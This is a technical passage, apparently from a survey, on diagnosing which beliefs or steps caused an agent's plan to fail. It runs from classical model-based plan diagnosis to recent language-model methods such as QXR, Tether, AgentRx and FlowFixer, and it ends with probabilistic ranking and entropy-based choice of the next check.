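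This shortcut is a poor way to find where an error began. The algorithm marks the last step that wrote each wrong value, but a false belief often enters much earlier. If the sales file was stale, both steps in {s2, s4} worked properly, and the agent would go on trusting the table it built from that file. De Jonge, Roos and Witteveen (2008), in *Primary and secondary diagnosis of multi-agent plan execution*, give a similar example of a suitcase that fails to appear at the airport. Any of eight steps, from labelling to the final transport, could have lost it. The algorithm returns "transport to arrival belt" only because that step was the last to affect the suitcase's location. Other steps are equally informative here, so the choice is arbitrary.

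### The landing-gear case

Even finding the right step may not be enough to explain a failure. In *Diagnosis of multi-agent plan execution*, De Jonge, Roos and Witteveen imagine a pilot agent that takes part in an airport's air traffic control system. The pilot carries out a landing procedure that includes deploying the landing gear, but the aircraft makes a belly landing.

The *primary diagnosis* identifies the action that failed and, if possible, how it failed. Here the failed action is deploying the gear, and the fault is "landing gear not locked". The *secondary diagnosis* looks for why the action failed. A faulty sensor indicated that the gear was already extended and locked, so the pilot believed that the action had succeeded. De Jonge and colleagues divide secondary diagnosis into equipment diagnosis (the sensor), environment diagnosis (for instance the weather) and agent diagnosis,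 which can include the agent's false beliefs. They treat responsibility separately. It might lie with the pilot, the maintenance agent, or the airline agent that cut the maintenance budget.

The failed action is relatively easy to find. The plan lists "deploy the landing gear" and specifies its effect, and a belly landing shows that the effect didn't occur. The false belief is harder to find because the plan doesn't list it. The landing would look the same whether the pilot wrongly believed the gear was down, knew it was up but couldn't lower it, or forgot about it. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs evidence about the sensor reading and how the pilot interpreted it.

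De Jonge and colleagues give two more reasons why secondary causes are harder to diagnose. Equipment, weather and agents are each involved in several actions, and they can change state several times during one plan. A step happens once, so the program only has to determine whether it was normal. For a sensor, the program also has to determine when the fault began and which other actions it affected.

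The 2008 version of the framework allows an agent's beliefs to serve as "health modes", the values that a diagnosis can assign to a component, such as "normal" or "abnormal". But de Jonge and colleagues note that it is generally impossible to say in advance which beliefs are normal and which are faults, because that depends on the context. A broken sensor is a fault on every flight, but the belief that the gear is locked is true on most flights and was false on this one. A program therefore needs to know the actual state of the gear before it can classify the belief, and the pilot in the landing-gear case didn't have that information.

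Naming the belief also takes more computation. The fast algorithm works only if a component is either normal or abnormal in some unspecified way. If a diagnosis must specify how a component was abnormal, finding any diagnosis is NP-hard. De Jonge and colleagues prove this for secondary diagnosis by translating the logic problem 3-SAT into a plan. Each logical variable becomes, for example, a true-or-false property of an agent, and each condition becomes a plan step that outputs "true" only if the properties satisfy it. If every output is "true", finding a diagnosis means finding property values that satisfy all the conditions. An agent can thus quickly learn that "the pilot was abnormal" would account for the landing, but finding a diagnosis such as "the pilot believed that the gear was locked" is the NP-hard kind of problem.

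In practice, the outlook is better than this worst case. De Jonge and colleagues suggest first finding a diagnosis that labels faulty components only as "abnormal", then refining it one component at a time. This is efficient if each of these components is the only explanation for at least one wrong value, because the program can then test each one's possible faults separately.

### Evidence from other plans

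The suitcase example shows how an investigator can trace a failed step to its cause. A fault in any of the eight steps could explain one missing suitcase. But if other passengers' luggage from the same flight arrived, the flight was normal, as were the loading, unloading and transport steps that all the luggage shared. That leaves labelling, transport to sorting, and sorting.

Suppose the suitcase then turns up in Amman (AMM) instead of Amsterdam (AMS). One possible secondary diagnosis is that the sorting machine's sensor reads S as M. This would also explain why luggage for LGS went to LGM, and it predicts that luggage for HVS will go to HVM. A damaged label could also explain the single suitcase, but it would predict no errors with other luggage. The investigator can therefore test the sensor hypothesis on suitcases not yet sorted.

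The same approach would work for some false beliefs. If the sales agent mistook dollars for euros because it always assumes euros, its other reports on dollar accounts should be wrong by the same exchange rate. If it misread a single column heading, those reports should be correct. An agent with only one failed run can't make this comparison.

### Diagnosing the planner's own assumptions

Older work started from the assumptions instead of the actions. Birnbaum, Collins and colleagues (1990) gave a chess-playing planner an explicit model of its planning. The planner stored the reasons for each of its expectations in a *justification structure*, much as a truth maintenance system does. When an expectation failed, the planner used these reasons to trace the failure back to a belief to reject.

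Two rules guide this search when an expectation fails. If the expectation needed all of its supporting beliefs to be true, at least one of them must be false, so together they form a conflict set. If any one of them would have been enough, all of them must be false. The planner can also rule out any belief that it observed to be true while carrying out the plan.

The main example is the *fork*, a chess tactic that attacks two pieces at once. A black pawn threatens White's rook and knight, and no move protects both. White saves the more valuable rook and loses the knight, although the planner had expected to block every threat to its pieces. That expectation rested on three others: that moving the knight would remove the threat, that the planner would make this move, and that it would do so before the capture. The second depended on the move being in the planner's queue and having the highest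 priority.

The planner then considers each time when it might have saved the knight. Before Black's attack, the rescue was not yet in the queue. On White's turn it was in the queue, but saving the rook had priority. After that it was too late. Each time suggests a different repair: noticing the threat earlier, giving the knight priority, or delaying the capture by putting Black in check. Only the first works in this position. The planner traces that repair back through the model to its method of detecting threats, which looks just one move ahead. It can thus work out for itself that it needs to look for forks sooner.

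Here the diagnosis does find a faulty assumption about the planner itself. Birnbaum and colleagues point out that a repair can either correct such an assumption or change the planner's behavior to make it true. For example, a robot that overestimates how much it can lift should correct its belief, but a planner that wrongly assumes it will notice threats in time can change how it looks for them.

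The method has two weaknesses for finding causes. The planner stops as soon as it finds something it can repair, so the belief it identifies is worth changing but may not be the only false one. Programmers must also write down how the planner works and the reasons for its expectations. Birnbaum and colleagues built the system and reported that it could diagnose four kinds of failure, including warnings that came too late and incomplete knowledge of the rules. They gave no figures for how often its diagnoses were correct.

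Roos, Witteveen and de Jonge objected that this approach ignores errors in carrying out the actions. A planner with sound assumptions can still fail because a wheel slips. In a follow-up, *Plan Debugging in an Intentional System*, Collins, Birnbaum and colleagues described an agent that uses its model of itself to determine whether its planning or its execution caused the failure.

### Teams whose members disagree

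In a team, one agent's belief can be checked against another's. Meir Kalech and Gal Kaminka developed *social diagnosis* for teams whose members must act together. Each agent chooses its current behaviour based on its own observations, beliefs and role. If two agents choose incompatible behaviours, the diagnosis identifies which agents disagree and which beliefs led to their choices.

Suppose two aircraft must land together at a landmark, but one lands and the other flies on. The first believes they have reached the landmark, and the second believes they haven't. These beliefs can't both be true, so they form a conflict set of two. The agents can then compare their evidence, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them is wrong. Social diagnosis also misses any false belief that the whole team shares. If both aircraft mistake the same hill for the landmark, they land together in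 the wrong place, and there is no disagreement to detect.

Comparing beliefs can take a lot of work, since each agent may have many and every query requires communication. Kalech and Kaminka, in *On the Design of Coordination Diagnosis Algorithms for Teams of Situated Agents*, therefore split the process into phases and combined different algorithms for each. Their more formal paper, *Towards Model-Based Diagnosis of Coordination Failures*, proves that diagnosing such failures is NP-hard even when the model's only rules require agents to do certain things at the same time or forbid them from doing so.

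*Diagnosis of Multi-Robot Coordination Failures Using Distributed CSP Algorithms*, by Kalech and colleagues, tested several algorithms on simulated and real Sony Aibo robot dogs. Algorithms that needed less computation generally produced worse diagnoses. Asynchronous backtracking, in which the robots search systematically and undo choices that lead to contradictions, was an exception. It beat a randomised local search on both quality and running time, the reverse of the usual result for other problems of this type. The experiments concerned coordination between robots, so they don't show how well an agent can find a false belief in its own plan.

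### Plans with private steps

Agents that share a plan may keep parts of it private. STRIPS, a standard notation for planning, describes a state by listing the facts that are true, and each action adds or removes facts. In the multi-agent version, an action is *private* if it involves only facts that no other agent's actions use or change. For example, a delivery company might tell its partners that a parcel has arrived without revealing how it moved the parcel between its own depots. De Jonge and colleagues show that STRIPS plans can be translated into their framework, using one true-or-false variable per fact.

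*Diagnosis of Single and Multi-Agent Plans* (Witteveen, Roos and colleagues, 2005) describes a distributed diagnosis scheme that suits this situation, although its designers did not present it as a privacy method. Each agent works out which of its own steps contributed to an observed value. Those steps are the agent's share of a conflict set if the value is wrong, or of a *confirmation set* if it is right. The agents tell each other which values they observed and whether these were as expected, but keep their lists of steps to themselves.

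In the paper's example, three agents carry out a plan and observe three objects at the end. One object has a wrong value, and the steps that led to it (the conflict set) are a1, a2, a3, a4, a7 and a9. The other two objects have the right values, and the steps behind them include a1, a2, a3, a4 and a7. Removing these from the conflict set leaves only a9. The agent that carried out a9 can work this out without the others learning what the step was.

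The inference assumes that a faulty step rarely produces a correct value, so it can treat a whole step as sound when only part of it was. If the sales agent reads the right number of rows from a file but wrongly assumes the amounts are in euros, the correct row count is taken as evidence that the step was sound, even though the false belief came from that step.

Privacy can also make the diagnosis incomplete. Witteveen and colleagues found that combining the agents' separate minimum diagnoses may miss some minimum diagnoses of the whole plan. An engineer diagnosing a machine could resolve this by taking more measurements, but a plan's earlier states are gone, so the agents have to exchange more information instead.

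### From diagnosis to recovery

How an agent should recover depends on the cause of the failure. In the landing-gear case, repeating the action and checking the same sensor would produce the same false reassurance. A pilot who knows the sensor is faulty can ask the control tower to look at the wheels. De Jonge and colleagues use the secondary diagnosis to list the later steps the same fault will affect and to work out which goals are still achievable. The primary diagnosis is less useful for this because a failed step is over, while a broken sensor or a false belief persists.

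Roberto Micalizio and Pietro Torasso connected diagnosis to recovery more closely. In their 2007 work, as de Jonge and colleagues describe it, the model of each action includes the *belief state* of the agent that carries it out, and the agents monitor and diagnose these belief states during the run. In planning research, a belief state is usually the set of situations that an agent considers possible. When an agent detects that an action has failed, it first tries to repair its own part of the plan, and if that doesn't work, its team tries to repair the plan together. Starting with local repair makes sense because each action provides something that later actions need, so a successful local repair leaves the other agents' plans intact.

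### How well the method carries over

Unlike most things an agent might want to diagnose, a plan comes with a model. The planner built the plan using a description of what each step requires and changes, and a diagnostic program can use the same description to make predictions. This is enough to find steps that may have caused the failure, but several assumptions that are reasonable for circuits don't hold for plans.

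Steps do not fail independently. Suppose a plan contains five journeys by the same luggage carrier and all five fail. If each journey independently fails once in 100 runs, all five should fail together once in ten billion runs. A carrier breakdown that happens once in 100 runs is a far better explanation. A program that counts abnormal steps would treat the breakdown as five faults, and might instead choose an unrelated pair of faults that also fits the observations. Roos and Witteveen, in *Diagnosis of plan execution and the executing agent*, add *causal rules* such as "if one journey fails, later journeys with the same carrier fail too". Other rules link failed actions to a fault in the agent itself. The program can then replace a long list of failed steps with a short list of causes and predict which later steps will fail. Like a broken carrier, a false belief affects every step that relies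 on it. But somebody has to write the rules, which requires knowing beforehand which steps rely on which beliefs.

The world also changes while the plan runs. A client list can be current when the agent reads it and out of date an hour later, although the agent did nothing wrong. De Jonge and colleagues account for such changes by including events in a diagnosis, each of which gives a component a new value at a certain time. Observations often don't show exactly when an event happened, so the researchers usually date it to the first step at which its effect shows. This convention is harmless for predicting what comes next, but the recorded time is unreliable evidence of when a belief became false.

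The framework assumes that the agent carried out the plan as written. It cannot diagnose a step that the agent skipped, repeated or performed in the wrong order, and de Jonge and colleagues left these cases to future work. If bad weather diverts an aircraft to another airport, for example, the model no longer describes what happened, and the program needs the new plan before it can diagnose anything.

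The evidence for plan diagnosis itself consists mainly of definitions, proofs and invented examples. These show what follows from a correct model, but not how often an agent with an imperfect model would identify the right belief. To identify a belief at all, the agent would need a model that includes its beliefs as well as the steps that depend on them. In the sales report example, the four steps alone give the diagnoses {s1}, {s2, s3} and {s2, s4}. None of these includes the belief about currency, so an agent that repeated s2 would add up the same dollars as euros again.

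## Does the method work on beliefs written in ordinary language?

The method partly works on beliefs written in ordinary language. When an agent keeps its beliefs as English sentences, a language model can find contradictions among them and narrow each one down to a few sentences, much as a theorem prover would. But the classical guarantees depend on an exact description of how the system should behave, which a language-model agent doesn't have.

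*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains why such a description is hard to write. Testing any system requires a way to tell correct behaviour from incorrect, and software testers call the difficulty of finding one the *test oracle problem*. An adder has one correct output for each pair of inputs, but an agent that writes a sales report can produce many acceptable versions, and what counts as acceptable depends on the context and the reader. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes, most of which use a language model to supply the missing criterion for correctness.

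### A language model as the consistency test

He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, replaced the theorem prover with a language model. Their method, QXR, takes a list of claims in plain English and tries to remove the contradictions while keeping as many claims as possible:

1. A language model, the *judge*, reads all the claims and answers "consistent" or "inconsistent". If it answers "consistent", QXR stops.
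2. Otherwise QuickXplain, the halving procedure from classical diagnosis, calls the judge on smaller selections of claims until it has isolated a minimal conflict.
3. A greedy algorithm chooses a hitting set by repeatedly picking the claim that appears in the most remaining conflicts.
4. QXR deletes the chosen claims and returns to step 1.

Users can divide the claims into overlapping groups, and step 2 then finds one conflict for each inconsistent group. The greedy choice may delete more claims than necessary. An exact solver would avoid this, but using one on agent traces brought no gain. In He and colleagues' experiments, the whole list formed a single group, so each round found one conflict and deleted one claim from it, using a fixed rule to break ties.

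On the sales report, QXR's result would depend on which belief the rule deletes from each conflict. Suppose the agent holds the two observations fixed and runs QXR on its four beliefs, and QuickXplain returns the conflict {b1, b2}. If the rule deletes b1 (the file is current), the rest is consistent and the result is {b1}. If it deletes b2 (the amounts are in euros), the conflict {b1, b3} remains. Deleting b3 then gives {b2, b3}, while deleting b1 gives {b1, b2}, which is larger than necessary because deleting b1 alone would have been enough. In each case, QXR gives the agent one possible repair and doesn't list the alternatives.

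Holding the observations fixed is another change to the published method, which allows any claim to be deleted. If the agent had entered "the total differs from the ledger" as a claim, QXR could have restored consistency by deleting that observation rather than the belief that caused the failure.

### Why checking pairs is not enough

A simpler method would show the judge two claims at a time. This would take 435 calls for 30 claims and 4,950 for 100, and it would still miss contradictions that involve more than two claims. In the sales report, any two of the claims "the file is current", "the amounts are in euros" and "the total differs from the ledger" are compatible, but all three can't be true together.

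He and colleagues prove that much larger sets can have the same property. Their construction amounts to a puzzle in which ten people each work in one of nine offices, and for every pair of people there is a claim that the two work in different offices. Any two of these 45 claims can be true together, but all 45 cannot, because at least two people must share an office. Even 44 of the claims are always compatible, since the two people in the missing claim can share. A method that looks only at small groups of claims would never find the contradiction.

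### How well it works

He and colleagues compared QXR with showing a model the whole list of claims once and asking for the largest consistent subset. They built lists of roughly 30 claims from two fact-checking datasets, VitaminC and FEVER, and used seven language models as judges.

Models that saw the whole list once usually removed the contradictions, but they also threw out many sound claims. On VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 62 per cent of the claims it should have kept, compared with 96 per cent with QXR. The F1 score combines the share of sound claims kept with the share of kept claims that are sound. Across all seven models, it ranged from 0.96 to 0.98 with QXR and from 0.61 to 0.95 without it. Asking the model to reason step by step, or giving it worked examples, did not bring its results up to the level reached with QXR.

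The advantage was smaller on FEVER, where the conflicts are often simpler. Claude Opus 4.6, the newest Claude model in this comparison, scored higher there without QXR (0.989 against 0.964). On a third dataset, made of retrieved documents that disagree, QXR improved the scores of four of the five models. The method therefore seems most useful when contradictions are subtle and sound claims are worth keeping.

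These tests are easier than diagnosing an agent in that every contradiction planted in VitaminC is between two claims. The high scores there therefore don't show that QXR can find conflicts among three or more claims, such as the one in the sales report.

### When the judge is wrong

QXR always ends with a consistent list if its judge is perfect. When the judge can make mistakes, He and colleagues can prove only that the final list contains none of the conflicts QXR extracted along the way. Those conflicts may not have been real, and the list may still contain others.

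The proofs also assume that the judge is *monotone*, meaning that if it labels a set of claims inconsistent, it also labels every larger set containing them inconsistent. Logic guarantees this for a theorem prover, but a language model may detect a contradiction between two sentences alone and miss it when they are among 30. QXR checks the full list first, so it stops immediately if the judge misses the contradiction there. A non-monotone judge can also cause errors in QuickXplain, which discards half of the list based on a single answer.

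Some contradictions are hard to judge in a long list because they depend on every claim. For example, a list might describe a ring of switches, with one claim for each pair of neighbours about whether they are in the same position or opposite ones. The claims are consistent only if the number of "opposite" claims is even. Changing any claim from "same" to "opposite", or the reverse, changes the correct answer, so a judge has to keep track of them all.

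A false alarm causes QXR to delete a claim that contradicted nothing. The risk of error grows with the number of calls to the judge. If a judge were right 98 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, a run of 20 calls would be free of errors only about two-thirds of the time. He and colleagues called the judge once per question rather than taking a majority vote, so their results include the effect of such errors. The high scores suggest that errors were uncommon on these lists, but they could be more common on others.

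### Consistent beliefs can still be false

Even a perfect judge would not reveal which claim in a conflict is false. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of research on belief revision, gives the example of an agent that believes John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and the two are compatriots. The agent then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. It could restore consistency by giving up any one of the three beliefs, and logic does not favour any of these choices.

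Theories of belief revision resolve such cases with a ranking of how reluctant the agent should be to give up each belief. Almeida and Casals note that these theories offer little guidance on where to get the ranking. A version of QXR has been proposed, without tests, in which each claim has its own deletion cost, so that claims from unreliable sources are deleted first.

The benchmark doesn't measure whether QXR deletes the false claim either. Its scoring accepts any smallest set of deletions that restores consistency. If a list contains a true claim and its false counterpart, a method that always deletes the true one can get full marks. This scoring is reasonable for a system that needs a coherent summary, but an agent diagnosing a failed plan needs further evidence, such as the date of the sales file or the heading of its currency column.

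### Recording what each belief rests on

An agent can avoid some of this guesswork by recording its reasons for each belief when it forms the belief. Several recent memory systems for language-model agents do this with notes in English, reviving the idea of truth maintenance.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, arrange an agent's memories in a graph whose links show which memories support others and which ones the agent used in a decision. When new evidence arrives, a language model determines which memories the evidence updates or contradicts. The program marks those as superseded and then follows the links. It marks a conclusion as needing verification if the conclusion rested on a superseded memory, and marks a decision as historical if the decision used such a conclusion. In the sales example, if the agent learned of a later file, the program would mark b1 as superseded, the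 computed total as needing verification and the decision to publish it as historical. The client list would keep its status because no link leads to it from b1.

PACMI never deletes a memory, because an outdated fact is still the right answer to a question about the past. It answered all such questions correctly, while a comparison system that let a language model rewrite old memories got 42 per cent right.

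The benchmark has 100 invented cases with three questions each. PACMI answered 297 of the 300 correctly, and the best competing method answered 271. But PACMI received all the dependency links from the benchmark's annotations, and the competing methods didn't. The links always formed the same two-step chain. PACMI's perfect score at identifying affected memories therefore shows only that the program follows links correctly, not that an agent could work them out for itself.

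The links also contributed little to the final answers. Most of PACMI's advantage came from a separate check for questions that assume an outdated fact; without it, accuracy fell from 99 to 83 per cent. When Wang and colleagues instead stopped changes from spreading along the links, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six memories, and the model's input usually included the new evidence and most of the affected memories anyway.

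*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tests a system called Tether, in which the language model writes the links itself. The paper's main example is an agent that publishes software. In one session, the agent verifies a library that uses a machine-learning model signed with a certain key. The library passes, and the agent stores that result. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The stored result was true when the agent wrote it but is now false, and the key appears in neither the result nor the request.

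An agent can usually see the reasons for a conclusion when it reaches it, even if it can't see the event that later undermines the conclusion. Tether uses this by having the model record exactly which items a result depends on when it stores the result. Before the agent next reads its memory, a program follows these links through the whole store. If anything a result depends on has failed or has a newer version, the program shows the result as unsettled, and the agent checks it again.

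In simulated histories, an agent with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 844 of 1,364 items that had become unsafe because something they depended on had failed. With Tether, it published 4 and ran 37 per cent fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. A larger view of the memory did not replace the links. Even when the ordinary memory showed a record about the failed item, the agent often did not connect it to the item it was about to publish. When it decided such cases without a new check, it published the item in 199 of 318.

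Both systems start with a belief that new evidence has shown to be outdated and follow the links forwards to its consequences. To diagnose a failed plan, an agent would have to follow them backwards from a bad consequence. The links could be used this way, since tracing them back from the wrong total would lead to the file and the currency. Neither experiment tested this, so the figures don't show how well an agent with such a memory would find the belief at fault.

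### Constraints written by a language model

A list of conditions that a correct run must meet can also substitute for a system description. In *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes this list for each failed run. Some conditions apply throughout the run and come from the agent's tool descriptions and any written policy. The model writes the others step by step, based on what has happened so far.

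Each condition has a *guard*, which determines when it applies, and an *assertion*, which must then be true. In one example, a shopping assistant looks up a product and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. The condition counts the options in the tool's output and compares the total with the assistant's number. For the sales agent, the guard might be "the agent adds up amounts", and the assertion "all amounts are in the report's currency".

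AgentRx checks conditions with code where it can, and otherwise asks a language model. It records every violation together with the evidence. A language-model judge then reads the run and this log and names the critical step, defined as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. Barke and colleagues tested the method on 170 failed runs in which human annotators had marked that step. Using GPT-5, the judge named exactly the right step in the following percentages of runs:

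| Type of run | Judge alone | Judge with violation log |
|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 29.9 | 42.7 |
| Cloud-service incidents | 80.2 | 81.7 |
| Web and file tasks | 32.6 | 34.1 |
| Runs from two earlier benchmarks | 51.9 | 61.5 |

The log helped clearly on two of the four sets and hardly at all on the others. The retail tasks came with a written policy, which gave the model firm rules to turn into conditions, but the incident and web tasks had no such policy. Accuracy also depended on how the model wrote the conditions. When it wrote them all at once from the complete run, accuracy on the runs from earlier benchmarks was 47.4 per cent, no better than without a log.

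A violation can also draw attention to a symptom instead of its cause. In one web task, the coordinating agent wrongly believed that a PDF had been downloaded and planned the rest of the run on that belief. AgentRx attributed the failure to a much later event that was easy to detect, when a safety filter blocked a request at step 51.

A classical diagnosis must resolve every conflict, but the judge in AgentRx can ignore a violation it considers irrelevant. This keeps badly written conditions from forcing the diagnosis to include something that wasn't at fault, but nothing prevents the judge from dismissing a violation that points to the actual cause.

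Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) use more formal conditions in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*. Their system, FlowFixer, repairs workflows that users assemble from ready-made blocks, or *nodes*, such as a call to a language model or a database search. For each node, a language model writes assertions in a small formal language. These assertions check whether required inputs and outputs exist, whether nodes ran in a sensible order, and whether the output fits the task (for example, whether a travel plan stays within the user's budget).

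FlowFixer then gives each node a suspicion score, which is higher the more of its assertions the node violated and the earlier it comes in the workflow. It favors early nodes because one bad output can make every later node look faulty. The fast algorithm for plan diagnosis has the opposite preference. In one case, a workflow produced a summer itinerary for Iceland with unsuitable activities and no hotels. FlowFixer traced the problem to an early node that left out the season and the hotels when it split the request into subtasks. It then rewrote that node's instructions.

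On 443 failed workflows, FlowFixer identified the responsible node in 84.4 per cent of cases and repaired 71.3 per cent. Without the symbolic representation and assertions, those figures fell to 59.8 and 47.0 per cent. DoVer, a competing method that modifies a run and executes it again, identified the right node in 79.6 per cent. When FlowFixer identified the right node, it also chose the right type of cause, such as "poor prompt design", 87.9 per cent of the time, so it got both right in about 74 per cent of all cases.

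Besides the assertions, FlowFixer relies on a store of what it learned from earlier failures and from its own unsuccessful repairs. Removing that store lowered the accuracy for nodes to 55.1 per cent, an even larger drop than removing the assertions caused. A workflow with fixed nodes is also easier to diagnose than an agent that chooses its next action freely, because the workflow's structure already shows which outputs each node depends on.

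QXR, AgentRx and FlowFixer keep the classical separation between finding a conflict and deciding what to blame for it. This is useful because people can inspect the evidence for a conflict even when they don't trust the final choice. A program can prove that a run violated a formal assertion, but the assertion itself may be wrong because it depends on the model's account of correct behaviour.

### Assumptions that nobody stated

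A conflict set can contain only beliefs that are on the list. Suppose the sales agent's file is current but in dollars, and the agent never wrote down its assumption about the currency. A judge that reads the remaining beliefs may also assume euros. It will then conclude that a current file contradicts the wrong total, so the conflict {b1, b2} shrinks to {b1} and the agent will discard a good file. A more careful judge would allow for a different currency and report no contradiction, which leaves the total unexplained.

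Tether shows that such omissions can lead an agent to publish many more unsafe items. In one experiment, the model recorded fewer of the links between items when the user explained how they depended on each other in one session and the agent verified them in another. The share of unsafe items that the agent published rose from 0.6 per cent to 9.4 per cent when the explanation came in an earlier session than the verification, and to 22.1 per cent when it came in a later one. The agent published 40 of the 81 unsafe items that had a missing link, compared with 1 of the 370 whose chain of links was complete.

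A system can try to recover missing links between beliefs from the conversation. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, which looks for pairs of beliefs that might depend on each other, using clues such as a shared task or the word "because". For each pair, it uses a language model to check whether the second belief would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. For example, a review at 3pm on Friday is feasible only if the user is free that afternoon, so StateGraph records a strict dependency. If the user later mentions a flight that afternoon, StateGraph withdraws the plan for the review.

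This question filters out beliefs that merely concern the same topic. With the question, StateGraph wrongly withdrew 5.2 per cent of the beliefs that should have survived, compared with 19.0 per cent without it. But on a benchmark of 50 invented cases, the search for possible pairs found only 62.5 per cent of the true dependencies, and the later question can't recover a pair that the search missed. The same model both proposes and verifies the links, so it may make the same mistake twice.

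Generated conditions can catch a belief that the agent never expressed. The T-shirt check works whether or not the assistant explained how it counted, and a check on the currency column would likewise expose the sales agent's assumption. But the conditions have to include that currency check, and if the model writing them also assumes the amounts are in euros, it will probably leave the check out.

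## What if several beliefs could be to blame?

When several beliefs could be to blame, an agent can estimate how likely each diagnosis is and then look for evidence that distinguishes between them. Using logic alone, the sales agent can only narrow the diagnosis to {b1}, a stale file, or {b2, b3}, a wrong currency together with an upload that didn't replace the old page. Hipler and colleagues list the usual next steps: rank the diagnoses by size or probability, compute only the top few, and make new observations to rule out the rest. To rank by probability, the agent needs to know how often each belief tends to be false, which it can't learn from the conflicts.

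### Probabilities for the sales report

Suppose that the file was stale (b1 false) in 5 per cent of past reports, the currency was wrong (b2 false) in 10 per cent, and the upload failed to replace the old page (b3 false) in 10 per cent. Suppose also that these errors are *independent*, meaning that knowing whether one occurred doesn't change the probability of the others. De Kleer and Williams make the same assumption about electronic components. They calculate the initial probability of a diagnosis by multiplying the failure rates of the components in it by the success rates of all the others.

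Of the eight true/false combinations of b1, b2 and b3, five fit the observations. (The client list, b4, affects neither symptom and can be left out.) Dividing each probability by the total for all five gives its probability now that the failure has happened:

| False beliefs | Calculation | Before the failure | Given the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 only | 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.90 | 0.0405 | 68% |
| b2 and b3 | 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 | 0.0095 | 16% |
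| b1 and b2 | 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.90 | 0.0045 | 8% |
| b1 and b3 | 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.10 | 0.0045 | 8% |
| b1, b2 and b3 | 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10 | 0.0005 | 1% |
| Total | | 0.0595 | |

The belief b1 is false in four of the five rows, and the probabilities of those four add up to 0.05. The probability that the file is stale is therefore 0.05 / 0.0595, or 84 per cent. The agent can be fairly confident that the file is stale, but much less confident that nothing else is wrong.

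This calculation treats the symptoms as equally likely under all five combinations. De Kleer and Williams similarly assume that every possible value of a quantity is equally likely when a diagnosis doesn't predict one. An agent with more detailed knowledge can do better. For example, if the report's total were off by exactly the exchange rate between dollars and euros, {b2, b3} would become much more likely, since a stale file would rarely produce that error.

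### When errors share a source

Now suppose the agent took its beliefs about both the currency and the upload behaviour from the same setup note, which may be outdated. Each belief is still false 10 per cent of the time, but both are false 8 per cent of the time. That leaves 2 per cent for b2 alone, 2 per cent for b3 alone and 88 per cent for neither. The stale file is still independent of the note.

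| False beliefs | Calculation | Before the failure | Given the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 only | 0.05 × 0.88 | 0.044 | 35% |
| b2 and b3 | 0.95 × 0.08 | 0.076 | 60% |
| b1 and b2 | 0.05 × 0.02 | 0.001 | 1% |
| b1 and b3 | 0.05 × 0.02 | 0.001 | 1% |
| b1, b2 and b3 | 0.05 × 0.08 | 0.004 | 3% |
| Total | | 0.126 | |

The probability that the file is stale falls to 0.05 / 0.126, or 40 per cent, and {b2, b3} becomes the best diagnosis, even though the symptoms and the individual error rates haven't changed. In this example, {b2, b3} is a better diagnosis than {b1} when the two beliefs are false together more than about 4.4 per cent of the time. An agent that knows only how often each belief is false can't tell whether they are false together that often.

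De Kleer and Williams say that their method could be extended to dependent faults, but that this would require "voluminous data". Independence is often a reasonable approximation for a circuit whose multipliers and adders are separate parts, but it is a poor one for an agent, because many of its beliefs come from the same few sources.

Several of an agent's beliefs can be wrong at the same time if they rest on the same faulty memory item. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent solved three times out of three without a memory but failed with one. A language-model judge traced 52 per cent of these failures to a memory item that the agent had followed, and in 20 per cent of the failures the item itself was wrong.

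An agent that corrects one of those beliefs may not question the others. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's notes placed it in a bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. When it updated its notes, it corrected the room but kept the false claim about the pot. Similarly, in *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 400 scenarios about changes in a user's life and found that models had difficulty recognising that a change in one fact should invalidate related memories.

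Errors also spread from step to step. In *AgentEval*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) evaluated 450 runs of agents that handled customer service, data analysis and documents. They attributed 63 per cent of step failures to errors in earlier steps.

Finally, all of an agent's guesses come from the same language model, and a second model may not be an independent check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating quantities. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around their average, so averaging more of them would cancel out the scatter. But the models' averages tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same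 direction, with a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. If five models all answer that the amounts are in euros, the sales agent may have little more evidence than it had from the first answer.

An agent that records where its beliefs come from can include the shared source in its diagnosis. The sales agent could add a fifth belief, "the setup note is current", and record that b2 and b3 both depend on it. An outdated note then counts as one fault that explains both symptoms, much as a broken luggage carrier explains five failed journeys.

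### Choosing what to check next

Probabilities also help an agent decide which belief to check first. GDE, de Kleer and Williams's diagnostic program, chooses measurements by *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible diagnoses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

This logarithm gives entropy in bits. Entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain and one bit when two are equally likely. For each possible measurement, GDE calculates the average entropy that would remain, weighting each result by its probability. It then takes the measurement with the lowest expected entropy, since that should reduce uncertainty the most. GDE looks only one measurement ahead because comparing whole sequences would take too much computation.

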